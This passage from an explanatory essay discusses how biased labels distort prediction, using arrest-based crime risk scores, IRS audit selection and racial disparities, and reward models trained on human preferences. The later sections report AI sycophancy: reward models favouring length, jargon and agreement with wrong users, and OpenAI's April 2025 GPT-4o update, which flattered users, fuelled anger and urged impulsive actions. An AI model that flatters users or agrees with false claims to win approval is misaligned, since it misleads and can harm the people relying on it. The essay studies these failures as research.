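Some researchers reply that arrests for violent crime reflect offending much better than drug arrests do. Police have less discretion over whether to arrest someone for a violent crime. Victims can also describe their attackers in surveys, whether or not they went to the police, and the racial make-up of the attackers they describe roughly matches that of the people police arrest.

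Fogliato and colleagues examined this argument using police records of about 3.5 million violent incidents in 16 states between 2007 and 2016. Each incident involved one offender and one victim, each listed as Black or white.

| Offence | White offenders arrested | Black offenders arrested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
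| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

For these crimes, the label bias seems to run in the opposite direction from drug crime, with police arresting a smaller share of Black offenders than of white offenders. Much of the difference comes from where the offences took place. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, compared with 54% in and around Nashville. Police in each place arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates, but Memphis accounted for 51% of Tennessee's simple assaults by Black offenders and 5% of those by white offenders.

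These rates are close to the 25% and 50% in the worked example. Someone with a 20% chance of committing an assault that police record would have about a 5% chance of arrest in Memphis and 11% in Nashville. A model trained on both cities' arrests would therefore tend to understate the risk of reoffending for the kinds of people who are more common in Memphis.

The data do not show why the arrest rates are low. Police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. Record-keeping could also contribute, since a police force that fails to submit incidents that did not lead to an arrest will appear to solve more of its cases. Fogliato and colleagues tried to isolate the role of race with a regression, but the size and even the sign of the coefficient for race depended on which incidents they included. A single correction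 for race would therefore be unreliable.

The victim surveys are good evidence against a large national bias in one direction, but the comparison with them covers only totals, where opposite biases in two cities could cancel out. The police data are also incomplete. Fogliato and colleagues cite survey estimates that people reported only about two in five violent crimes to the police in 2019. If about half of reported offences lead to an arrest, as in these data, then about four in five violent offences lead to no arrest. The 16 states may not represent the rest of the country either.

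### Choosing a better label

A developer could predict arrests only for the most serious crimes. Murder has the highest arrest rate, but it made up only 0.3% of the incidents in these data, so a model would have few cases to learn from. Other serious crimes can have low arrest rates. Only about a quarter of recorded rapes led to an arrest, so a model of all violent crime could understate the risk from sex offenders compared with people who commit assaults. A separate model for each type of crime would avoid that problem, and tools already exist for violence against intimate partners. Differences between places such as Memphis and Nashville would remain. Separate models for each place might remove them, but most places don't have enough data.

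Convictions exclude some wrongful arrests, but they still miss offences for which police arrested nobody. Conviction rates also depend on the chance that an arrest leads to a conviction. In the worked example, if 60% of arrests in each neighbourhood led to a conviction, the conviction rates would be 3% and 6%, and one neighbourhood would still look twice as risky. If prosecutors were more likely to drop cases from one neighbourhood, the gap would change. Convictions are the better label only if removing wrongful arrests matters more than any bias that prosecutors and courts add.

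Leaving out neighbourhood requires no new data, but it depends on an assumption about offending and leaves past arrests in the model. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring the outcome the model is meant to predict for a small group of people. Data from that group may be enough to test which features help, even if there is too little to train a model. For crime, this would probably mean confidential surveys. Fogliato and colleagues caution that existing surveys of this kind mostly cover young people in a few places, so the results may not apply to older offenders elsewhere.

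### How much bias would overturn a finding

Researchers who can't measure the label bias can still calculate how large it would have to be to change a conclusion. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) does this for COMPAS, a risk score used in Broward County, Florida. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than white defendants. Critics replied that the score was equally well calibrated for both groups. Both sides judged the score against recorded rearrests, not offences.

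Among white defendants, COMPAS had a false alarm rate of 23% (the share of those not rearrested whom it rated high-risk) and a miss rate of 48% (the share of those rearrested whom it did not rate high-risk). If some of the white defendants who were not rearrested had in fact reoffended, and COMPAS had rated between 23% and 52% of these hidden reoffenders high-risk, counting them correctly would lower the false alarm rate and raise the miss rate. Black defendants already had a higher false alarm rate and a lower miss rate, so both racial gaps would grow.

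Fogliato and colleagues assumed for simplicity that no arrests were wrongful and that some white defendants, but no others, had reoffended without being arrested. They then varied which white defendants these were to look for the best and worst cases.

| Finding based on recorded arrests | Effect of hidden reoffenders |
| --- | --- |
| COMPAS is equally well calibrated for both races | Could be false if 4% of white defendants were hidden reoffenders, and would be false in every case at 7% |
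| COMPAS has an AUC of about 0.69 for white defendants | True AUC could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.76 at 5%, or from 0.51 to 0.84 at 12% |
| A score built on Pennsylvania sentencing data overstates white offenders' risk | Could be false if 3% of white offenders were hidden reoffenders |

On another calibration test, 20 hidden reoffenders would be enough to overturn the COMPAS finding if all of them scored 8 out of 10. In Pennsylvania, 1,001 hidden reoffenders among 31,607 white offenders could make the apparent bias disappear. If there were that many, lowering white offenders' scores to match the arrest data could create a bias that the original scores did not have.

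These are extreme cases, and the calculation does not show how many hidden reoffenders there were. The result also depends on the assumption that they were all white. That is reasonable if white offenders are more likely to avoid arrest, as surveys suggest for drug crime, but the violent crime data from 16 states suggest the opposite. An auditor should therefore test both directions.

Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, provided software for calculations of this kind and applied it to 14 common fairness datasets. They found that small errors in the labels could make many fairness results uninformative. The most robust check was comparing how often a model selects people from each group. But that comparison does not use the labels, so its robustness to label errors is no reason to think it measures fairness better.

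Extra assumptions can make the results much more precise. Fawkes and colleagues could calculate the exact true miss rate of a model trained on the COMPAS data when they assumed that, within each racial group, an offender's chance of appearing in the records did not depend on other characteristics. That assumption would be wrong for simple assault in Tennessee, where an offender was about twice as likely to be arrested in Nashville as in Memphis. Fawkes and colleagues warn that an unrealistic assumption can create a false sense of security, and recommend starting with as few as possible.

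## Tax audits: predicting any error or the amount owed

Tax officials can check a random sample of tax returns, whereas police cannot investigate a random sample of people for crimes. Researchers can therefore compare the errors a tax agency looks for with the errors it would find if it checked every return. Such comparisons suggest that the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits Black taxpayers more often than others partly because of the kind of error it has chosen to predict.

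### How the IRS selects returns

Americans calculate their own tax and report it on a return. In an audit, the IRS asks for evidence that the return is correct. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) count 780,627 ordinary audits among about 148 million returns for 2014, or roughly one in 190. The IRS conducts about 70% of its audits by mail. Mail audits usually cover only a few items, and if the taxpayer doesn't reply in time, the IRS generally disallows the item it asked about.

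The IRS selects some returns for audit because they break a fixed rule or because someone sends in a tip, and it selects others using predictive models. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn et al., 2022) explains that since the 1970s the agency has used classification models, which estimate whether a return contains an error. The details are confidential, but the IRS does not collect data on race or use race to select returns.

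Many audits concern the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a refundable credit for low- and middle-income workers. If the credit exceeds the tax a person owes, the government pays them the difference. In 2014 it was worth up to $496 for a worker without children and up to $6,143 for one with three or more. A qualifying child generally has to be related to the claimant and live with them for more than half the year. About 19% of taxpayers claimed the credit in 2014, and they received about 52% of the audits. An automated system called the Dependent Database selected roughly three-quarters of the claimants who were audited. According to public documents, its purpose is to find people who don't qualify for refundable credits.

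### Estimating race from names and addresses

Elzayn and colleagues had no record of taxpayers' race, so they estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from first name, surname and neighbourhood. Suppose a taxpayer's first name is twice as common among Black people as among others, the surname three times as common and the neighbourhood four times as common. About 12% of Americans are Black, so the starting odds are 0.14. Multiplying them by 2 × 3 × 4 gives odds of 3.3, or a probability of 77%. This calculation assumes that first name, surname and neighbourhood are independent among people of the same race, which is not quite true.

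They then estimated the gap in audit rates, D, in two ways. The first counts a taxpayer with a probability of 77% as 0.77 of a Black taxpayer and 0.23 of a non-Black one. The second fits a straight line to audit rates at each probability and reads off the difference between 0% and 100%. In large samples, the two methods give

D − E[Cov(Y, B|b)]/Var(B) and D + E[Cov(Y, b|B)]/Var(b),

where Y is 1 if the IRS audits the taxpayer, B is 1 if the taxpayer is Black, and b is the estimated probability. If both covariances are positive, the true gap lies between the two results. The first is positive if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than others with the same estimated probability. The second is positive if, among people of the same race, it more often audits those with higher estimated probabilities. Elzayn and colleagues found that both conditions held when they matched tax records to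 North Carolina's voter register, which records race.

| Taxpayers | Audit rates, first method: Black / other | Audit rates, second method: Black / other | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 1.24% / 0.43% | 1.71% / 0.36% | 2.9 to 4.7 |
| EITC claimants | 2.99% / 1.04% | 3.73% / 0.85% | 2.9 to 4.4 |
| Everyone else | 0.40% / 0.30% | 0.47% / 0.29% | 1.3 to 1.6 |

The 2025 journal version by Elzayn and colleagues gives the same overall range, 2.9 to 4.7. The range for people who don't claim the EITC is less certain, because the researchers could not establish that the second covariance was positive for this group. The main result also held when they used addresses alone, which gave a gap of 0.70 to 1.74 percentage points, compared with 0.81 to 1.34 in the main analysis.

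Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the EITC, and the IRS audits claimants more than other people, but this explains only about a fifth of the racial gap in audit rates in the researchers' preferred breakdown. Differences among claimants account for 70% to 73% of the gap. Other reasonable breakdowns put that share anywhere from 32% to 83%.

### The chance of an error and its size

Suppose taxpayer A has an 80% chance of owing another $500, and taxpayer B has a 20% chance of owing another $20,000. A model trained on whether a return contains an error will rank A first. A model trained on the amount owed will rank B first, because

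expected amount = P(error | X) × E[amount | error, X],

and a yes/no label leaves out the second factor. One hundred audits of people like A would find 80 errors and $40,000 on average, while 100 audits of people like B would find 20 errors and $400,000.

A third ranking accounts for the cost of the audit. Elzayn and colleagues estimate that an average audit of an EITC return costs the IRS $370 in staff time if the return reports substantial business income and $23 if it doesn't. If auditing B costs $370 and auditing A costs $23, A again ranks above B.

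| | Taxpayer A | Taxpayer B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of an error | 80% | 20% |
| Expected amount | $400 | $4,000 |
| Cost of the audit | $23 | $370 |
| Expected amount per dollar of cost | $17 | $11 |

Black and colleagues found the same pattern in real returns when they compared taxpayers by income. They first showed that the IRS's audit rates did not match the distribution of errors across incomes. After 2010, the IRS audited people with incomes between about $6,700 and $26,000 at a higher rate than people in any higher tenth of the income distribution. But the share of people who understated their tax by more than $200 rose with income, and the average understatement was largest in the top tenth.

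When Black and colleagues trained more flexible yes/no models, accuracy improved, but audits moved further from high-income to middle-income taxpayers, possibly because small errors on simpler returns are easier to predict with confidence. Standard fairness techniques reduced some of the differences between income groups but also sharply reduced revenue.

When models were trained to predict the amount owed, audit rates rose roughly with income, much as they would have if the IRS had known everyone's true tax. For the same number of audits, these models also raised significantly more revenue than the yes/no models, even those with no fairness constraint. But when the researchers chose audits purely by return on cost, nearly all the audits fell on lower-income taxpayers, even though the model still predicted amounts.

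### Why random audits are needed

Ordinary audits would be a poor source of labels for these models because their results, like arrest records, partly reflect past enforcement. If the IRS rarely audits people like B, it has few records of what they owe. A mail audit limited to questions about a child can miss hidden business income, and the record then understates the error. When someone doesn't reply, the IRS generally disallows the credit, even though the person may have qualified. Elzayn and colleagues note that non-response is more common among Black taxpayers.

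The IRS's National Research Program avoids much of this problem by auditing a random sample of returns almost line by line. It samples some kinds of return more heavily than others, and researchers use weights to correct for that. Both studies used the nearly 72,000 returns it audited for 2010 to 2014. Only about 2% of the audited returns for 2014 came from the programme.

Random audits also make it possible to check whether Black claimants face more audits simply because they underreport more tax. For people of a given race who underreport by an amount k,

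P(audit | k, race) = P(k | audit, race) × P(audit | race) / P(k | race).

Ordinary audits provide the first factor on the right, and the race estimates provide the second. The denominator has to come from random audits because it describes everyone of that race, including people the IRS would not normally choose to audit. Elzayn and colleagues found that Black EITC claimants tended to underreport more than others, but the IRS audited them at higher rates at every level of underreporting.

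Random audits are expensive because examiners spend many hours on people they have no particular reason to suspect. Based on the hours examiners record, a random audit of an EITC claimant costs an average of $264 without substantial business income and $1,111 with it, compared with $23 and $370 for ordinary audits. Even random audits miss some evasion, especially among people with very high incomes. This is a greater problem for Black and colleagues' comparison across the income distribution than for Elzayn and colleagues' work on EITC claimants.

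### Wrongly claimed credits or all unpaid tax

The choice between a yes/no label and an amount does not seem to explain the racial gap. Elzayn and colleagues tested both, with $100 as the threshold for an error. Compared with predicting the amount, predicting the yes/no label led to a higher audit rate for Black claimants relative to others in models of all unpaid tax, but a lower one in models of wrongly claimed refundable credits.

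The choice of which dollars to predict mattered much more. The researchers trained one model to predict the amount of refundable credits a person had wrongly claimed, and another to predict all underreported tax, including those credits. They trained both on random audits of EITC claimants and tested them on held-out returns. For comparison, they also ranked returns by the true amounts, which no agency could know in advance. Each method selected 1.45% of claimants, the share the IRS audited.

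| Returns ranked by | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Underreported tax found per year | Audit cost per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted wrongly claimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% | $2.3 billion | $13 million |
| Predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% | $4.1 billion | $134 million |
| True wrongly claimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% | $4.0 billion | $23 million |
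| True total underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% | $8.9 billion | $99 million |

Selecting audits with a model that predicts wrongly claimed credits produces audit rates close to the IRS's actual rates of 2.99% for Black claimants and 1.04% for others. Selecting them with a model that predicts total underreporting reverses the gap and uncovers 79% more unpaid tax.

The reversal happens because the two models select different people. Some people with substantial business income hide so much of it that they appear poor enough for the EITC. The tax they owe can be very large, while the amount of a wrongly claimed credit is capped. These people are disproportionately non-Black. About 0.2% of non-Black claimants are among the top 1% of those who underreport business income, compared with 0.05% of Black claimants.

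Errors about children are more common on Black claimants' returns than on other claimants' returns (27% against 16%). Elzayn and colleagues did not study the reasons, but they suggest that differences in marriage rates contribute. Someone who lives with an unmarried partner generally can't claim the partner's child, even if they help support the child.

There is strong evidence that the IRS's choice of target contributes to the gap, but it is indirect because the IRS's models are confidential. The target does not account for the whole gap. Selecting audits with perfect knowledge of who had wrongly claimed credits would still have left a gap of 1.1 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for the predictive model and 2.0 in the actual audits. Prediction errors may explain the difference. The IRS uses birth records to check whether a claimant is related to a child, and the father's identity is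 missing for 54% of children on Black claimants' returns, compared with 37% for others. When Elzayn and colleagues removed from their own credit model six features whose distributions differed markedly by race, the gap shrank substantially and the model performed about as well.

I would not treat the model that predicts total underreporting as racially neutral. It selects other claimants for audit at 3.8 times the rate of Black claimants, whereas a ranking by true amounts would reduce that ratio to 2.2. It must therefore miss a larger share of the biggest underreporters among Black claimants than among others.

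### The case for the existing policy

The strongest argument for auditing credits is that it is cheap. Switching to predicting total underreporting would multiply the cost of EITC audits by about ten. Spending the extra $121 million would uncover another $1.8 billion in unpaid tax, or about $15 for each extra dollar spent. Using the higher costs from random audits, the return would be about $6. The change therefore looks worthwhile even on cautious assumptions, although appeals and unpaid bills would reduce the amount collected.

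The $23 cost of a mail audit may also be an underestimate. Bipartisan Policy Center's *Efforts to Address Equity and Efficiency in EITC Audits* says that an average EITC audit can be closed in five hours, and $23 would cover far less than five hours of an examiner's pay. The paper also says that high-income returns are far more complex and need a live caseworker.

The IRS could not change quickly without enough trained staff. Between 2010 and 2019, the number of examiners who conduct audits by mail fell by 15%, and the number who conduct them in person fell by 25–40%. But the agency could reduce the racial gap without changing the share of audits that go to returns with substantial business income. When Elzayn and colleagues held that share at its existing level in a simulation, targeting total underreporting still selected relatively fewer Black claimants than targeting credits did.

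The comparison of returns on cost also depends on which costs and benefits researchers include. Black and colleagues counted only auditors' time. Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2025), in *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*, used comprehensive internal accounts and estimated that an extra dollar spent on auditing the top tenth of earners yields more than $12, compared with $5 for people with below-median incomes. Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025), in *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance*, found that face-to-face audits generally make people report more accurately afterwards, while mail audits sometimes have the opposite effect. A model trained on the money found in a single audit would not account for these changes in later reporting.

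Audits also burden taxpayers, who spend an average of about 30 hours on a mail audit. About two-thirds of EITC audits take place before the IRS has paid the refund, which low-income families may be relying on for rent or car repairs.

The law on improper payments only partly explains why the IRS audits EITC returns at a high rate. The Bipartisan Policy Center reports that the share of EITC payments that were improper rose from 24% in 2020 to 32% in 2022, though many of the errors were honest mistakes. Federal law requires agencies to measure improper payments, so the IRS has to audit some EITC returns at random. But Elzayn and colleagues point out that the law does not fix the number of ordinary audits, and that Congress does not require the IRS to put wrongly claimed credits ahead of other unpaid tax. The high audit rate dates from a 1997 political deal in which the Clinton administration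 agreed to stricter enforcement to preserve the credit's funding. If the IRS wants to lower its improper payment rate, it still has an incentive to concentrate on credits, because unpaid tax on hidden income counts towards that rate only if the income also affects a credit.

### The agency's response

In May 2023, IRS commissioner Daniel Werfel wrote to Senator Ron Wyden, chair of the Senate Finance Committee, that the agency's initial findings supported the conclusion that Black taxpayers may face more audits than their share of the population would suggest. He stressed that any estimate by race was uncertain and that the IRS would never use race to select returns. The changes under review included a model that would target broader tax issues instead of wrongly claimed EITC payments.

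IRS Commissioner Werfel told Wyden that the agency had begun to change its selection algorithms and would audit fewer low-income taxpayers and more high earners, partnerships and large corporations, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Readout of Briefing with IRS Commissioner Werfel*. Werfel (2023) updated members of Congress that September in *Commissioner Werfel Letter On Audit Disparity Issues*. Elzayn and colleagues write that the IRS also planned to study whether it could check more business income by mail, which would make those audits cheaper.

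The estimates published in 2025 cannot show whether these changes worked, because they cover returns for 2010 to 2018. It can take up to six years after filing for nearly all audits of a year's returns to finish, so in 2026 the records for returns filed since the changes may still be incomplete. The IRS could check its selection sooner by running its new models on past returns, estimating race in the same way, and comparing how often the models select Black and other taxpayers.

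## Language models trained on human approval

Developers have no record of which chatbot answers were good comparable to an audit, which can establish roughly what a taxpayer owed, so they ask people to choose between two answers to the same question. These choices serve as a label for quality, but like costs and arrests, they can differ systematically from what they are meant to measure. Models trained on them often write too much, and some flatter their users. This may be because the model has learned people's preferences incorrectly, or because people really prefer such answers even though the designers would rather not supply them. Better records of people's choices would correct only the first problem.

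### How choices become a reward

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge body of text, and then train it on example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. People's choices usually come in after that, in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developers fit a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score r, using the Bradley–Terry formula:

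P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and an answer that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

Suppose people choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. The formula fits these choices best when the longer answer's score is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, so the reward model learns to add that much for length alone.

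Next, the developers train the language model to write answers with high scores. They subtract from each score a penalty, λ times a measure of how far the model's answers have moved from those of the starting model. If training finds the best balance between score and penalty, each answer's probability is its original probability multiplied by e^(r/λ), where r is the answer's score, and rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. For two equally good answers that were equally likely at the start, the odds of getting the longer one become 1.5^(1/λ) to 1.

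If λ is 1, the model gives the longer answer 60% of the time, as often as people chose it. But *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) normally sets λ to 0.04, which would make the odds of the longer answer about 25,000 to 1. Even the paper's stronger penalty, with λ at 0.12, would make them 29 to 1. Real training stops well short of this optimum but pushes in the same direction, so the model can end up giving the longer answer almost every time, even though people only mildly prefer it.

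The 60% could mean that everyone picks the longer answer slightly more often than not, or that 60% of people always want more detail and 40% always want less. A single score per answer cannot distinguish these cases, and the model would give everyone long answers in either case.

### Early evidence on length and agreement

Singhal and colleagues trained models on three sets of comparisons. They measured length in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

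| Dataset | Source of the choices | Longer answer preferred | Average length before and after training | Share of reward gain not due to length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebGPT | Human annotators | 55.7% | 100 → 230 tokens | 2% |
| Stack | Upvotes on a technical forum | 59.6% | 203 → 257 tokens | 53% |
| RLCD | Generated automatically | 63.1% | 59 → 94 tokens | 27% |

The pairs were not matched for quality, so in some of them the longer answer was probably better. The researchers calculated the last column by comparing the rewards of answers of similar length before and after training.

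The reward models exaggerated the preference for length. On WebGPT, people chose the longer answer only 56% of the time, but the correlation between length and reward among answers to the same question was 0.72. The reward models were most confident about pairs where the longer answer had won, and their most confident errors were mostly on pairs where it had lost. This fits the tendency of networks to learn easy features first. On these data, the heavy reliance on length largely misrepresented what people prefer. The RLCD labels came from a program that prompted a model for better and worse answers, so the RLCD figure doesn't measure human preferences.

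The researchers also replaced the reward model with a reward for getting close to a target length. The resulting answers beat the starting model's in 56%, 59% and 64% of comparisons on the three datasets, while answers from ordinary training did so in 58%, 58% and 63%. The judges were language models, which may favour long answers, but that can't fully explain the results, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model did worse on WebGPT and RLCD even though those answers were longer still.

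In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a user who is wrong. They used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of answers from the AI company Anthropic on 23 features, then used those features to predict which answer people preferred. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors that an answer would be preferred, though truthfulness also made this more likely. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

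In another experiment, a user stated one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model for Anthropic's Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time. The agreeing answers were unusually persuasive because the researchers had picked each one from 4,096 attempts.

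Crowdworkers also tended to choose the correction that came with an explanation, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. They did not hold the misconceptions themselves and were not allowed to look anything up, so this part of the problem probably comes from failing to recognise the truth rather than from preferring flattery.

### Changing one feature at a time

Ordinary pairs of answers differ in many ways at once. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) isolated five features: length, structure (such as numbered lists), jargon, flattery and vagueness. A language model rewrote each answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote the result to remove that feature, so that both versions had been rewritten. The researchers compared the choices of four reward models and three general language models with the majority choice of three people, using 100 pairs per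 feature.

For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the majority on more than half of the pairs. In their training data, when only one answer had jargon, people had chosen it 54.4% of the time, perhaps because experts use technical terms. The reward models then favoured jargon even when it was the main difference between two answers. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model.

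The models chose answers with lists 89.5% of the time, but the reward models did so about as often as people did, so their preference for lists accurately matched a real human one. A designer who thinks an argument reads better as prose would have to overrule users' taste.

Flattery is harder to classify. The general language models chose the flattering answer about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people, so a developer who used them as judges would reward flattery more than people do. The reward models chose it slightly less often than people, but disagreed with the human majority on about 41% of pairs. This disagreement is not evidence of a bias towards flattery, because two judges choosing at random would disagree half the time.

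### When agreement is appropriate

A chatbot should agree with a user who is right, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) recorded both whether the user's claim was valid and how agreeable each answer was. A language model did the grading, and its judgements matched human labels about 92% of the time in two checks.

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Margin for valid factual claims | Margin for invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
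| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +14.5 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +14.2 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +4.1 points | −2.3 points |

The margin is the share of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one. Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in the first two datasets, close to the 60% in the worked example.

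In Chatbot Arena, users vote on answers in their own conversations. The large margin for invalid claims suggests that they like being told they were right in a quarrel even when they weren't. Their votes seem to accurately record a preference that designers should not serve.

HH-RLHF, the Anthropic data that Sharma and colleagues also used, comes from crowdworkers who judged answers as if they had written the questions themselves. They favoured agreement mainly where it was appropriate. But detecting that an answer agrees with the user is easier than working out whether the user is right, so a reward model trained on these judgments could still learn to reward agreement in general. It would then have learned a spurious correlation even though the crowdworkers' choices were sound.

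Human choices may not be the main source of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy on three benchmarks after each training stage of three open models. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Sharma and colleagues had also found sycophancy in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning began.

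However, many of the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning came from larger models that had already gone through preference training, so the open models may have picked up the effects of human approval indirectly. The three models are also small, with three to eight billion parameters, and companies that train on feedback from their own users may get different results.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

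On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. The training added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company believed that this signal and other changes, including ones involving memory and fresher data, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

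Before release, the model generally did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, though they did not specifically flag sycophancy. OpenAI launched it because the users had responded positively.

That trial was a poor test of the new signal because its measures included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model that had learned to earn approval would probably do well on it, just as the health care cost model did well when its developers tested it on cost.

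On Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics looked good, and offer some users an early test version. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

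The ratings probably accurately reflected what the users who gave them liked at the time. If so, collecting more would not have helped. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment separating the effect of the ratings from those of the other changes.

Memory may also affect sycophancy after training. OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later tested 14 models and found that placing a matching user profile just before a question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points.

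### Lower scores for African American Language

People's choices can also put some groups of users at a disadvantage. African American Language is a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation, spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) translated 1,843 test questions and their answers into African American Language, using rules that speakers had helped to validate. They compared how 17 reward models scored the translations and the originals, which were in what they call White Mainstream English.

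All 17 models picked the answer marked as better less often on the translations. The drop averaged four percentage points and was statistically significant for 12 of the models. When a user asked for a partner's phone PIN, one reward model correctly scored a refusal above an answer that gave out a PIN in the original, but reversed the order in the translation. If translation does not change which answer is better, as the researchers assume, these are errors in predicting people's preferences.

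The models also gave translated answers lower scores than the originals. Even when the question was in African American Language, all 17 models scored a mainstream English answer higher. But on 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, six scored the mainstream version higher, nine scored the African American Language version higher, and two showed no clear difference.

Neither test is ideal. The human-written texts were mostly social media posts with no question attached, unlike what reward models normally score. The machine translations had the right format, but speakers had rated texts produced by the pronunciation rules only about three out of five for naturalness. The low reward scores may therefore partly reflect odd spellings rather than the dialect itself.

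It is also unclear whose preferences the low scores represent. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less desirable and less trustworthy than one that used standard English. Some users may want replies in standard English. But if annotators gave answers low scores because they looked down on the dialect, the reward models would have learned a prejudice that designers shouldn't cater to. Developers publish little about who their annotators are, so we can't tell from the scores alone which explanation is right. Developers could ask speakers of the dialect to compare replies to their own questions, and let each user choose how the chatbot writes.

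### Controlling length and editing answers

Singhal and colleagues tried several ways to reduce the influence of length. They balanced the data so that longer answers were preferred no more often than shorter ones. They added examples that trained the reward model to score an answer to the right question above an answer to a different one. They also strengthened the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

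| Method | WebGPT: length, win rate | Stack: length, win rate | RLCD: length, win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 230, 50% | 257, 50% | 94, 50% |
| Balanced lengths | No result | 148, 57% | 82, 44% |
| Mismatched answers added | 139, 49% | 256, 58% | 112, 44% |
| Stronger penalty | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |

The win rates measure how often language models judged a method's answers better than those from ordinary training. If the judging models favour long answers, the win rates are biased against methods that shorten answers.

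Balancing made answers much shorter and better on Stack. On WebGPT, it reduced the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, hardly better than chance, so the model had learned little apart from length. On RLCD, the correlation between length and reward fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. Balancing therefore helps most when the data contain other signs of quality that a network can learn.

Bharadwaj and colleagues used edited answers for training as well as testing. They took pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature, added it to the answer people had rejected, and kept the other as the preferred answer. Disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average, and scores on a general test of reward models barely changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose by 4.7 for structure and 3.8 for flattery.

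People had already rejected one answer in each of these training pairs, so the answers differed in more than the unwanted feature. The feature also appeared only in losing answers, which teaches a reward model to penalise it. Developers could make the model ignore the feature by adding it equally often to winning answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues regard the results for structure and flattery as overcorrection, since the original reward models already chose lists about as often as people did and flattery less often. This is a reasonable criticism for lists. But a designer who doesn't want to reward flattery just because people like it should expect the model to disagree with people more often, and needs a measure of success other than agreement with them.

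### Writing down the criteria

Explicit criteria let designers say which preferences they want to serve. Sharma and colleagues added a user's request for truthful answers to the start of the conversations that Claude 2's reward model scored. Using these scores to pick the best of many answers led to less sycophancy than using the same reward model without the request. The method was still far from perfect, because a reward model can't reliably reward true answers if it can't distinguish them from false ones.

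Badly chosen scoring criteria can increase inappropriate agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, that were likely to make an automated judge favour agreement. They trained a small language model with scoring instructions that either emphasised or suppressed these values. After 1,000 steps, the rate of inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher when the values were emphasised than when they were suppressed. Randomly chosen values raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others.

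The result comes from one small model, and the researchers had looked for values likely to cause problems, so it is not evidence against written criteria in general. But anyone writing instructions that call for supportive answers should also specify what the judge should do when the user is wrong.

### Outcomes a program can check

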